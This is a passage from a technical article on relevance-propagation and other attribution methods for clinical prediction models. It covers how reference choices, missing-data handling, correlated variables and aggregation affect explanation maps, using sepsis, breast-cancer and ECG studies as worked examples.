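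share of input i = wᵢ² / (sum of all squared weights)

This is the w² rule. For inputs that lie between a minimum l and a maximum h, they derived the zᴮ rule, which measures each input from one of those limits. An input's share is proportional to w × (x − l) if its weight w is positive and to w × (x − h) if w is negative. Neither product is ever negative.

Take the one-neuron sepsis model again, with weights of 0.8 for respiratory rate, 0.5 for pulse and −0.6 for albumin. This time the patient has an average pulse, with respiratory rate 2.5 above average and albumin 2 below. LRP-0 gives the pulse nothing. For the zᴮ rule, let the limits be −4 and 4, the values at which Rahman and colleagues cut off their standardised data. The shares are:

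| Rule | Respiratory rate | Albumin | Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| zᴮ | 48% | 33% | 19% |

Both rules let an average value receive relevance, as intended. But under the w² rule, the shares in this model are the same for every patient, whether the pulse is 60 or 160. In a deeper network the map varies because each hidden neuron's relevance varies, but the rule still divides that relevance in the first layer without using the measurements.

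The w² rule also depends heavily on units, because rescaling a variable changes its weight. If the model takes heart rate divided by 200, the variable's weight rises from 0.5 to 5 and its squared weight from 0.25 to 25. Its share then rises from 20% to 96%, although no prediction has changed. Shifting a variable doesn't change its weight, so the rule avoids the problem that Kindermans and colleagues found.

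Neither change affects the zᴮ rule's scores as long as the limits are transformed with the data. The rule's weakness is that it implicitly compares the input with a reference in which every variable takes the value that would most reduce the neuron's sum. For example, if heart rate has a mean of 100 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 20, a lower limit of −4 corresponds to 20 beats per minute, and an ordinary heart rate looks like evidence of sepsis by comparison.

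Montavon and colleagues found that both rules conserved relevance on pairs of handwritten digits. Both produced blurred maps, but the w² maps were not quite aligned with the digits, while the zᴮ maps were complete and well aligned. The 2022 paper *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* also uses the zᴮ rule, for an image network with normalised inputs. Laboratory values lack the natural limits and shared scale of pixels, so success on images is weak evidence that the rules will work on patient tables.

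### Choosing a reference patient openly

It seems better to state the reference input in clinical units, such as a heart rate of 75 beats per minute, because it then stays the same however the programmer scales the variable. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both allow this. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the reference input back through the layers.

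One then has to decide what to compare the patient with. Suppose the patient's heart rate is 118, as in the last column of the table that opened this account, and the weight is 0.5 per standard deviation:

| Reference | Heart rate | Score for 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Average patient in the unit | 100 | 0.45 |
| Same patient three hours earlier | 88 | 0.75 |
| Healthy adult at rest | 75 | 1.08 |

A doctor deciding which patient to see next might want the score that compares a patient with the unit, while a doctor wondering why an alarm has just sounded would want the score that compares the patient with their own state three hours ago.

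LRP-0 can also use such a reference if a programmer shifts the inputs so that the chosen patient becomes all zeros and adjusts the first layer's biases to keep the predictions the same. Kindermans and colleagues used the same manipulation to expose the problem. The scores then describe departures from the chosen patient, although in a deep network they won't add up exactly to the difference between the two patients' predictions.

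Kindermans and colleagues warn that even an explicit reference can fail. Shifting all pixels equally did not affect integrated gradients with a black image as its reference, but adding a checkerboard pattern did. Neither change affected PatternAttribution, because it derives its reference from how the inputs vary with the neuron's output in the data. Such a reference is harder to explain to a doctor than a healthy adult with a pulse of 75.

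### Breast-cancer therapy and the trouble with mixed data

Yang and colleagues encountered these difficulties in a breast-cancer study, an early clinical use of LRP, and avoided them by changing the data. The patients' tumours had hormone receptors but were negative for HER2, a protein that some breast cancers produce in excess. Doctors often disagree about whether to treat such tumours with antihormone therapy or chemotherapy, and the model predicted which one they had chosen.

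Each patient had 199 fixed features, such as details of the original tumour, and a sequence of up to 15 events, such as operations and new metastases, with 189 features per event. An LSTM processed the events, a separate network processed the fixed features, and the final layer combined their outputs. After training on 1,048 patients, the model's choice was correct for 76.2% of the 150 test patients, against 71.5% for a simpler network given only the average of the events. A clinician reviewed 69 of the test cases and agreed with the original decision in 75.4% of them, while the model's choice matched it in 81.2%.

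Nearly all the features were binary, coded 1 or 0. The exceptions were age and three laboratory markers: the numbers of cells positive for the oestrogen and progesterone receptors, and Ki-67, which indicates how fast a tumour is growing. Yang and colleagues found that LRP's results were "much less explainable" when they mixed these numbers with the binary features, even after normalising them. They do not report the size of this effect.

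They therefore turned the numbers into categories. They divided age into three groups of almost equal size and split the markers at thresholds that doctors use, such as 20% for oestrogen-receptor cells and 30% for Ki-67.

Replacing normalised age with three age groups probably helped because zero means different things in binary and normalised features. In a binary feature, zero means that something is absent, and a feature such as "metastasis in the liver" gets its full weight whenever it is present. In normalised age, zero is the average, so age gets no relevance for a patient of average age. With three age groups, every patient has a 1 in one of them, so age can always receive relevance. However, grouping can separate two patients who are a year apart in age and put two who are 15 years apart in the same group.

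Coding a variable as categories still leaves a hidden reference. Suppose the weights for young, middle-aged and old are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. Since exactly one of the three indicators is always 1, adding 0.4 to each weight and subtracting 0.4 from the bias doesn't change any prediction. The weights become 1.0, 0.5 and 0, so the score for being old changes from −0.4 to 0.

To check their code, Yang and colleagues built a task with a known answer. They joined 1 to 32 handwritten digits into a sequence and trained an LSTM to classify whether it contained a zero. The LSTM was right 97.2% of the time. They then added up the relevance of all the pixels in each digit and checked whether the zeros scored highest. The AUROC was 0.987, so a randomly chosen zero would nearly always outscore a randomly chosen other digit. In one sequence, a 6 also scored high, but it looked so much like a 0 that the model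 had probably treated it as one.

The check is good evidence that the code could find a decisive event in a long sequence. It doesn't test the harder part of the clinical problem, because every input was a pixel on the same scale and the check didn't measure how relevance was divided within a digit.

For the real patients, the researchers listed the features that most often had high relevance, and the therapies these features favoured agreed with treatment guidelines. Positive oestrogen-receptor status and older age favoured antihormone therapy, which is the usual choice for receptor-positive tumours and easier for older patients to tolerate. Metastases in the lungs or liver, younger age and a high Ki-67 favoured chemotherapy.

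Some of the agreement required generous interpretation. "Complete remission of metastasis" was the second most frequent event feature in favour of chemotherapy, and Yang and colleagues read it as a hint of progressing cancer. They may be right, since a remission implies an earlier metastasis, but if the same feature had favoured antihormone therapy, one could just as easily have read it as a sign of mild disease.

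One of their individual cases also shows why totals are worth checking. The model gave the patient a 0.754 probability of antihormone therapy. The largest score was 0.728 for bone metastasis, which doctors regard as comparatively treatable, and the second largest was 0.160 for old age. The listed scores add up to 0.95, which is more than the probability, so about −0.20 must belong to unlisted features or have been lost or gained during propagation.

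### Values that nobody measured

Most cells in a patient table are empty until missing values are filled in. Ho and colleagues carried each measurement forward until the next one. They entered the average before a variable's first measurement and zero where the record showed no treatment. Afterwards, more than 94% of the cells were zero. They did not use LRP, and their model took hour-to-hour changes as its input. If a model took the original table as input, LRP-0 could give relevance to fewer than 6% of the cells, because it gives none to an input of zero.

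When the inputs are standardised, a missing value replaced with the average becomes 0 and gets no relevance. That seems appropriate for a test that nobody ran, but an average result also gets zero relevance, as does an abnormal result that the model ignores, so a zero score can't distinguish these cases. With another scaling, such as division by the largest value, the filled-in average would get relevance, and the map would show a score for a test that was never done.

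Treatments have a similar problem. Suppose a model predicts a risk 1.5 lower on the logit scale for patients who are not on dopamine. If "on dopamine" is coded as 1 and "not on dopamine" as 0, an untreated hour scores 0 and the bias includes the −1.5. Reversing the code gives the same predictions, but the untreated hour now scores −1.5. In the breast-cancer study, "no chemotherapy as part of first treatment" was among the most frequent features in favour of antihormone therapy. It could appear only because the researchers had given "no" its own column.

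Carrying values forward creates the opposite problem, because one measurement can be scored in many cells. Suppose a laboratory reports a lactate 2 standard deviations above average at hour 5, and nobody repeats the test. In a 24-hour table, that value fills 20 cells. If each cell has a weight of 0.05, each scores 0.1, and lactate totals 2.0. The same result at hour 23 would fill only two cells and total 0.2.

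The totals correctly describe this model, which responds more strongly to an earlier abnormal result. But the hourly scores are misleading, because a doctor would see lactate contributing at hour 17, when nobody had measured it for 12 hours.

One can solve this by treating the filling-in as another layer of the network. Copying a value into 20 cells is like connecting one neuron to 20 others, and LRP already adds up the messages in that case. The measurement at hour 5 then gets the full 2.0, the copies disappear from the map, and the total is unchanged.

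Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, face the same question in an intensive-care model that computes its scores from attention weights, not LRP. When a value is missing, the model mixes the last measurement with the variable's average, giving the measurement less weight as it ages:

filled-in value = γ × last measurement + (1 − γ) × average

Here γ falls from about 1 towards 0 over time. They call attribution to unobserved cells "ill-defined" and propose spreading those cells' scores equally over the hours when the variable was measured.

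Splitting the score of the filled-in cells equally between measurements can credit the wrong measurement. Suppose a first lactate measurement at hour 5 fills 14 later cells, which score 1.4 in total, and a second at hour 20 fills four more, which score 0.2 in total. An equal split gives each measurement 0.8. But the formula that fills the cells uses only the latest measurement and the average, so one can trace every filled-in value to its source. With standardised data, where the average is zero, the first measurement should get 1.4 and the second 0.2.

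Wang and colleagues' printed equation also doesn't match their description. It multiplies the redistributed amount by a factor that is zero in every observed cell, so the unobserved cells receive the scores instead. If a variable has no measurements, the equation divides by a tiny constant and can produce enormous scores. Their code may well do what the text describes, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to correct the equation first.

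### The value and the fact that someone measured it

A doctor usually orders a lactate test because something looks wrong, so the order itself contains information. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, a 2025 study of bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters that deliver drugs into large veins), notes that patients with many missing records may be healthier, because staff measure critically ill patients more often.

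Researchers add inputs that record when each variable was measured, so that a model can use this information. Rahman and colleagues give each variable three rows, which hold the latest value, the time since it was measured, and a missingness indicator. The indicator is 1 if the value is new and 0 if it is copied from an earlier time. In their example, one signal reads 2.1 at time 5 and is not measured again, so its three entries at time 25 are 2.1, 20 and 0.

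LRP can then score the value and the measuring separately. Suppose a model adds 0.6 × lactate + 0.7 × measured to the logit. The last column below rewrites the indicator so that 1 means "missing", which changes no prediction:

| Patient | Score of the value | Score of "measured" | Score of "missing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, 2 above average | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Measured, average | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
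| Not measured | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

For the second patient, the indicator lets the map show that the model responded to the lactate order even though the result was unremarkable. Without the indicator, the map would show nothing for lactate. But the indicator also has a zero value, which gets no relevance. If 1 means "measured", the map can't show that the absence of a test lowered the predicted risk, and if 1 means "missing", it can't show that the presence of a test raised it. The elapsed-time row has the same limitation. A fresh result has an elapsed time of 0, so it gets no relevance for being fresh, even if the model gives it more weight for that reason.

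The division becomes murkier when the model uses the two together. Suppose a hidden neuron responds to a high lactate only if the measurement is new:

h = ReLU(lactate + 3 × measured − 3)

For a new lactate of 2, h is 2. Neither input does anything alone, since a new but average lactate gives 0 and so does an old lactate of 2. Three methods divide the result as follows, the last two with an average, unmeasured lactate as the reference:

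| Method | Value | Measured | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 1.2 | |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | |

LRP-0 gives "measured" the largest score, so a doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that ordering the test raised the risk by itself. The sum of the two input scores can also mislead, because it is 5 and omits the −3 that LRP-0 assigns to the bias. Showing the value, the indicator and the bias side by side would be more honest for a neuron like this one.

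An indicator's relevance also depends on the hospital's testing practices as much as on the patient's condition. The study of bloodstream infections warns that indicators assume these practices are stable, but a new guideline or policy can change them. If a hospital starts testing every patient's lactate on arrival, the "measured" score for each test will stay the same, even though an order no longer means that someone was worried. In the bloodstream infection study, the methods for handling missing data performed about equally well with and without indicators. An indicator can therefore take relevance away from the values without improving the predictions.

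*Missingness as Signal* (2026) notes that intensive-care measurements differ in units, scale and patterns of missing values. If a monitor records a patient's pulse every hour, the indicator for pulse is almost always 1. It then behaves like a bias term, and any relevance it receives gives no information about the patient.

### Three numbers for one blood pressure

Rahman and colleagues note that clinical signals are often correlated, and blood pressure is an extreme case. Monitors report the systolic pressure (the peak of each beat), the diastolic pressure (the low point between beats) and the mean. The mean is roughly one third of the systolic plus two thirds of the diastolic, so a model can closely estimate any one of the three from the other two.

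Suppose the reference patient has a pressure of 120/75 with a mean of 90, and another patient has 90/60 with a mean of 70. The differences are −30, −15 and −20. Four models could all raise the second patient's logit by 1.2:

| Weights for systolic, diastolic and mean | Systolic score | Diastolic score | Mean score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −0.06 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −0.02, −0.04, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
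| −0.013, −0.026, −0.021 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.02, 0.04, −0.12 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

As long as the mean follows the formula, these models make the same predictions for every patient, up to rounding. LRP-0 describes each of them correctly. But a doctor would conclude from the first model that systolic pressure doesn't matter, and from the last that a low systolic pressure is protective.

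The data don't favour any of the four models, so which one training produces depends on details such as the random starting weights. Penalising large weights, a common technique that Ho and colleagues used, favours the third model, which spreads the relevance almost evenly. An even split is less of a problem than scores that cancel, but it makes each pressure look a third as important as it would alone. A variable that appears in the table once, such as albumin, could then outrank blood pressure just because blood pressure appears three times.

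Only the total of 1.2 is the same in all four models. The simplest precaution is to avoid duplicate variables when preparing the data. For example, Ho and colleagues combine blood pressures measured by cuff and by arterial catheter into one variable where this makes medical sense.

Merging is harder when variables overlap without measuring the same thing. For the patient in the breast-cancer study who was predicted to receive antihormone therapy, old age scored 0.160, in favour of the therapy, and being postmenopausal scored −0.057, against it. Yang and colleagues consider both signs consistent with clinical knowledge. But nearly all patients in the oldest group must be postmenopausal, so the model may have given age too much weight and used menopausal status to correct for that, as the last model in the table does with blood pressure.

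Carrying values forward produces the most complete overlap. The 20 cells that hold a single lactate result are identical, so if most patients have only one early test, training does little to determine whether hour 8 or hour 18 gets more weight. A lactate row that grows darker towards the end of the day may then reflect only where the weights happened to settle.

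## Combining scores over hours, variables and patients

A relevance map is usually too large to read cell by cell. The Danish early-warning system, with 34 variables over 24 hours, gives 816 scores for each prediction. Someone has to add up or average the scores before a doctor can use them, and how they do it can change which finding seems to matter most.

### Which totals add up

If the scores in a map add up to the output, so do the totals of any groups of cells, as long as each cell belongs to exactly one group. The groups can be variables, hours, or sets of variables such as all the tests of kidney function. Here is an invented map for a model without biases:

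| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Signed total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Creatinine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dopamine | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 11 |

The signed totals by variable and by hour both add up to the logit, which is 1. The absolute totals add up to 11, which conservation does not relate to the prediction.

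Heart rate's signed total of 0 and absolute total of 6 could come from two very different cases. In the first, the patient's pulse is steady at one standard deviation above average, and the model responds only to the change since the previous hour, with weights of −3 and 3. In the second, the pulse rises from one standard deviation below average to one above, and the model gives both hours a weight of 3. The signed total is correct in one sense in both cases, because setting both readings to the average would leave the logit unchanged. But it hides the rising pulse in the second case, while the absolute total makes the steady pulse in the first look like the most important finding. Showing the positive and negative subtotals, 3 and −3, loses less information but still does not distinguish the two cases.

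An average over hours does not show how long an effect lasted. Over 24 hours, a score of 2.4 in one hour and zero in the rest has the same average as a score of 0.1 in every hour. Averaging can also rank groups of different sizes differently than summing does. Suppose six vital signs score 0.2 each and 27 laboratory values score 0.1 each. The laboratory values have the larger total (2.7 against 1.2), but the vital signs have the larger average.

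Adding up scores by organ system helps when variables overlap, as the three blood pressures do. For example, laboratories calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, from creatinine, so the combined score of the two is more stable than either score alone. Deciding where each variable belongs is difficult. Lactate could go under circulation or metabolism, and including it in both would count its relevance twice. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, add up scores for groups of temperature and power sensors in a data centre, and point out that the groups only organise the display and do not model how the equipment is connected. Likewise, a high total for "kidneys" does not show that the kidneys are causing the illness.

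Some researchers process the scores so that they no longer add up to the model's output. Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, trained several convolutional networks to detect infections after surgery from a blood marker of inflammation. They scored each time step with class activation mapping, a simpler method than LRP whose scores add up to the logit. They then replaced negative scores with zero and rescaled each network's map to run from 0 to 1. Scores of 3, −3 and 1 become 1, 0 and 0.33, and the highest score in each map is 1 whether the patient's risk is 2% or 90%. Finally, they averaged the maps of all the networks.

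Averaging complete maps from several networks preserves conservation, since the result adds up to the networks' average logit. Wickstrøm and colleagues dropped the negative scores because patients without a condition differ so much that evidence against it is hard to interpret. They also calculated how much each time step's score varied between networks, which helps identify scores that depend on chance differences in training.

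### The Danish early-warning system

The 2020 journal version of the study by Lauritsen and colleagues uses one laboratory value fewer than the 2019 preprint, so each map has 33 variables × 24 hours = 792 scores. The data cover 163,050 hospital admissions of 66,288 adults from four Danish municipalities between 2012 and 2017. Separate models predict sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury.

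The definitions of these conditions affect what the relevance scores mean. The researchers defined kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, which is also an input, so creatinine should score highly whether or not it gives early warning. They lacked the oxygen measurements needed to identify lung injury directly, so they used the start of breathing support through a mask instead. The lung model therefore predicts a treatment decision, and its scores may partly reflect what prompts doctors to make that decision.

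The table shows how well the models performed at the onset of each condition and 24 hours earlier. The AUPRC summarises precision, the share of alarms that are correct, across all alarm thresholds. Guessing would give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients who have the condition.

| | Share of admissions | AUROC at onset | AUROC 24 hours before | AUPRC at onset | AUPRC 24 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
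| Sepsis | 2.44% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Kidney injury | 0.75% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Lung injury | 1.68% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

An AUPRC of 0.08 for sepsis a day ahead is better than guessing, but it means that most alarms would be false.

Relevance starts from the logit for the illness. The preprint gives only the positive-weights rule, while the journal version uses that rule in the middle layers and the squared-weights (w²) rule at the input. The network has no bias terms to absorb relevance. If the starting logit is positive, no score can be negative, so signed and absolute totals are the same. Lauritsen and colleagues wanted simple explanations in which each finding is either relevant or irrelevant, but this means a doctor cannot see which findings lowered the predicted risk.

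The squared-weights rule also limits how much the maps can differ between patients. Each of the 64 filters in the first layer covers four hours of 33 variables, or 132 values, and the rule always divides the filter's relevance among those values in the same proportions. Every patient's map therefore combines the same 64 patterns, at different hours and in different amounts.

A higher predicted risk usually leaves more relevance to distribute, but patients at very different risks can have the same total. The models end in a softmax, so the risk depends on the difference between the logits for sepsis and no sepsis, while relevance starts from the sepsis logit alone. If the sepsis logit is 2, the risk is 88% when the other logit is 0 and 27% when it is 3, but the total relevance is 2 in both cases.

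For individual patients, the system draws a timeline of the ten variables with the highest average relevance. The paper shows one patient for each condition, with predicted risks of 76.2% for sepsis, 90.4% for kidney injury and 83.8% for lung injury. Each measurement is a dot whose size shows its relevance and whose colour shows how its value compares with the whole dataset, from blue for the lowest 5% to red for the highest 5%. This is a good design because a doctor can see the measurement and its score together. However, the timeline leaves out the other 23 variables and doesn't show how much relevance they hold. A row for their total would show how much of the prediction the ten visible variables account for.

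Specialists in emergency medicine assessed the explanations by inspecting them, but Lauritsen and colleagues report no ratings and no comparison with another method. They had also discussed interim results with emergency clinicians throughout development, partly to make sure that the models had learned some accepted medical knowledge. The specialists' judgement is weaker evidence than a blind review would be, because the developers could keep revising the models until the results looked right.

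### Ranking variables across patients

To show what the models rely on in general, Lauritsen and colleagues averaged each variable's relevance over all patients who had the condition. They also plotted the individual scores, coloured by measured value. For kidney injury, high creatinine and low eGFR stood out.

They treated all hours alike to keep this view simple, so a variable that matters only in the final hour can rank the same as one that matters a little all day. The ranking also leaves out patients without the condition. When the system predicts sepsis a day ahead, most alarms are false, so doctors would mostly see maps for patients the ranking excludes.

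Patients with high totals also have more influence on an average. In this invented example, one patient has a total relevance of 5 and two others have a total of 1:

| | Pulse | Albumin |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4 | 1 |
| Patient B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patient C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average relevance | 1.47 | 0.87 |
| Average share of each patient's total | 40% | 60% |

Pulse has the higher average relevance because of patient A, although albumin matters more for the other two patients. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026), which computes Shapley values for survival models, uses shares like those in the last row. For each patient, it divides a variable's absolute score by the sum of all the absolute scores. It then averages these shares over patients separately for each prediction time, so the ranking of variables can change as the illness progresses.

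Shares do not show whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction, and they give a patient at 2% risk the same weight as one at 90%. Average relevance is better for finding what drives the highest predictions, while shares better describe the typical patient. If the original scores have signs, either average should come with separate figures for positive and negative scores. Otherwise, temperature could seem unimportant if fever raised the predicted risk for half the patients and a normal temperature lowered it for the rest.

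Nguyen and Guilloux also reduce the number of scores they calculate, by first treating each variable's whole history as one input and then dividing only the most influential histories into time intervals. This took 41–80% less computing time than a method that scores all the intervals together. LRP needs such shortcuts less, because adding up a variable's row of scores gives its total with almost no extra computation.

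### Comparing one prediction with the next

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Delta-XAI* that doctors often need to know why a prediction changed, rather than why it is at its current level. For example, a sepsis risk of 50% is good news if it was 90% an hour ago but bad news if it was 10%. In another of their examples, the risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. An attribution map for the last prediction still highlights whatever made the risk high, while the doctor may want to know what brought it down.

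Subtracting the earlier map from the later one seems an obvious solution. If both maps conserve relevance exactly, the change in the total equals the change in the output. Kim and colleagues divide this change into three parts:

change in output = scores of the newest hours + changes in the scores of the hours in both windows − old scores of the hours that dropped out

Take a model that reads the last three hours of a patient's pulse, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 from oldest to newest. The patient's pulse stays at one standard deviation above average:

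| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Scores for the prediction at hour 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | 6 |
| Scores for the prediction at hour 4 | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Change | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

All four cells in the last row are nonzero, although neither the pulse nor the prediction has changed, because each reading's weight falls as it ages. If the pulse at hour 1 had been 3 instead of 1, the output would have fallen from 8 to 6. The patient would seem to be improving at hour 4, but only because an old reading had left the window.

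The table lines up the two maps by clock time. Rajkumar and colleagues consider this necessary because subtracting the maps column by column would mix readings from different times. For the steady pulse, however, subtracting newest from newest and oldest from oldest gives three zeros, which better describes a patient whose condition has not changed. Clock time is the right choice for following the influence of a particular blood test, but matching columns by the age of the readings works better for seeing whether the recent pattern has changed. Totals by variable are the same either way, so they are the safest figures to compare.

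Subtracting LRP maps can itself be a form of LRP. A larger network can combine two copies of the original, one for each window, with a final neuron that subtracts the earlier output from the later one. LRP-0 at this neuron gives each copy a relevance equal to its contribution, so the earlier copy produces its usual map with the signs reversed. Adding the two maps is then the same as subtracting the original maps. With a positive-only rule at the final neuron, all the relevance would go to the later copy if both outputs were positive, and the explanation would omit the earlier prediction. Kim and colleagues warn that subtraction can also give misleading results for other attribution methods, such as those that learn which inputs to hide.

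The output bias, which includes the large negative term for the rarity of sepsis, is the same for both predictions, so it cancels when they are compared, although biases deeper in the network may not. With LRP-0, it is important to start from the logit rather than the probability. Suppose the logit rises from −0.1 to 0.1, which raises the risk from 47.5% to 52.5%. If relevance started from the probability, a finding that contributes 1 to the logit both times would score −4.75 in the first map and 5.25 in the second. Its score would rise by 10, or 1,000 percentage points, while the prediction rose by only 5 percentage points.

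Kim and colleagues also developed SWING, a method for explaining changes directly. It is a version of integrated gradients that uses earlier windows of the same patient's data as the reference, and moves between them through the recorded windows. They tested it on an LSTM that predicts deterioration in intensive care. Removing the 50 highest-scoring values at each time step changed the predictions by a cumulative 0.024 when SWING scored the values and 0.013 when ordinary integrated gradients did. The 14 other methods they tested did not include LRP. *DeltaSHAP* addresses the same problem with Shapley values, using only combinations of measurements that were observed.

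The advantage of SWING may depend on the data. Rajkumar and colleagues compared it with four other methods on 50 simulated temperature predictions and did not find that it was more faithful. They also propose a way to decide when to compute a new explanation. Their system computes one if the anomaly score moves unexpectedly, the inputs drift, or the last explanation gets too old. Otherwise it shows the last explanation and labels it as old. On simulated data, it needed new explanations at only about 8% of steps for temperature and 5% for power. A hospital could use similar triggers to avoid giving doctors a new explanation every hour, as long as it was clear how old the explanation was.

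### Maps that change within five minutes

In intensive care, predictions can come much more often. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) describes a transformer trained to predict circulatory failure every five minutes. Each patient's record covers a week, with 231 variables at 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 cells. One map of that size for every prediction would contain about 939 million scores in total.

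The researchers compared maps from adjacent steps for two patients who were already in circulatory failure. The maps differed sharply, although the researchers expected a patient's condition to change little in five minutes. Their main illustration uses GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over randomly chosen reference inputs and slightly altered copies of the patient's data, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Running the method twice on the same step would show how much. But they saw similar changes with integrated gradients, which doesn't sample randomly, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

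In the gradient-based maps, most of the relevance fell on the current time step. When the current step moves forward, the bright column moves with it, just as the largest score moved from hour 3 to hour 4 in the pulse example. This shift alone would make adjacent maps look different. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye and did not measure the differences, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference would remain after allowing for the shift. They did not test LRP, and two patients are too few to establish how common the problem is.

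An unstable map can also be a correct description of an unstable model. Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask over the inputs, partly because these can force scores to change smoothly over time. The resulting maps are easier to read, but the smoothness comes at least partly from the method, so it is poor evidence that the model behaves smoothly. Yadav and Subbian recommend two masking methods, DynaMask and ExtremalMask. In Kim and colleagues' tests, DynaMask did worse than integrated gradients, and the results for ExtremalMask were mixed.

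Yadav and Subbian say there is no clear way to combine maps from successive predictions. Conservation at least makes averaging possible. One can line up six hourly maps by clock time, count a reading as zero in any map whose window does not include it, and average them. The scores in the averaged map then add up to the average of the six logits. This map would highlight findings that stay relevant for hours but dilute a sudden drop in blood pressure that affected only the latest prediction.

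### From time points to frequencies

An electrocardiogram (ECG) contains more than a hundred readings per second, and a cardiologist learns little from any one of them compared with the pattern over many. A calculation called the Fourier transform splits any evenly sampled signal into its mean and a set of waves at different frequencies, which add up to the original signal. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) use it in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* to move relevance from time points to frequencies without retraining the model.

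They place two steps in front of the network, one that converts the signal into frequencies and another that converts it back. The network receives exactly the same signal as before, so its prediction doesn't change. LRP then continues through one extra layer, the conversion from frequencies back to time. If xₙ is the reading at time n and Rₙ is its relevance, then

relevance of a frequency = Σₙ (that frequency's part of xₙ / xₙ) × Rₙ

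The parts of each reading add up to the reading, so the fractions add up to 1 and the total relevance does not change.

Two readings are enough to see how this works. Suppose a model computes 3 × (second pulse − first pulse), and the pulses are 1 and 2. LRP-0 gives them scores of −3 and 6. The signal has a mean of 1.5 and a swing of 0.5 either side of it:

| | First reading | Second reading | Relevance |
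|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5/1 × (−3) + 1.5/2 × 6 = 0 |
| Swing | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5/1 × (−3) + 0.5/2 × 6 = 3 |
| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A reader might conclude from the original scores that the first pulse reading was reassuring and the second alarming. The conversion assigns all the relevance to the change between the two readings, which is what the model uses.

The formula divides by the reading, so it works only if a reading of zero has zero relevance. LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ meet this condition, but the squared-weights rule does not, so the formula would not work reliably on the Danish maps.

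Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on artificial signals, where a network had to detect up to four known frequencies. On average, 94% of the positive relevance went to the right frequencies. They also divided the signal into short stretches to show when each frequency mattered. This share was 80% with stretches half the length of the signal and 36% with stretches a tenth of its length, because short stretches cannot separate similar frequencies. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the same results as LRP in this nearly linear network.

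Vielhaben and colleagues then examined a convolutional network that sorts heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the ordinary map highlighted the tall spike in the middle, where a cardiologist would also look. The frequency map assigned much of the relevance to the mean of the signal. The mean received more relevance than any other component in 44.3% of the test beats. They conclude that the network had learned to rely on the mean instead of on features that cardiologists use.

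The finding is worth testing further, because the mean's relevance depends on which voltage counts as zero. The mean may also carry medical information. The data contain single beats padded to a fixed length. If the padding consists of zeros, a shorter beat has more of them and therefore a different mean. Shifting the recordings up or down without changing their shape would show whether the network depends on the mean.

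Scoring frequencies suits recordings with dense, regular readings and meaningful rhythms. Electroencephalography (EEG) is a natural candidate, since specialists describe brain activity by its frequency, but Vielhaben and colleagues did not test their method on it. They note that the time domain may be better for features that occur at a particular moment, such as the ST segment of a heartbeat. Their method treats each channel separately, so it can't reveal a relationship between two ECG leads or two EEG electrodes.

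Hourly hospital records are poorly suited to relevance scores for frequencies. A 24-hour table can only represent cycles between two hours and one day long, and a doctor has little use for the relevance of "three cycles a day" in creatinine. When a laboratory value is recorded once and copied into the later cells, its frequencies mostly reflect when the result arrived.

The same approach works with any reversible linear transformation, and some are easier to use at the bedside. For example, one could replace a patient's hourly pulse readings with the latest value and the changes that led to it. For the model that computes 3 × (second pulse − first pulse), this again assigns 0 to the latest value and 3 to the change.

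The choice of components still affects the explanation. Suppose the model only multiplies the latest pulse, 2, by 3. Using the mean and the swing as components gives them relevances of 4.5 and 1.5, while using the latest value and the change gives them 6 and 0. Both choices conserve the total of 6, but the second describes this model much more clearly.

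## Testing whether the scores describe the model

A map can have the correct total and still mislead, so one also needs to check whether its scores are faithful to the model. Doctors will also want to know whether the scores make clinical sense. A map can pass any one of these three checks and fail the others.

Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to ward B, and a badly trained model looks only at the ward. It adds 1.5 to the logit of anyone on ward B and ignores lactate, which is high in this patient. The model has no bias. Here are four possible maps:

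| Score for ward B | Score for lactate | Adds up to 1.5 | Describes the model | Looks sensible to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
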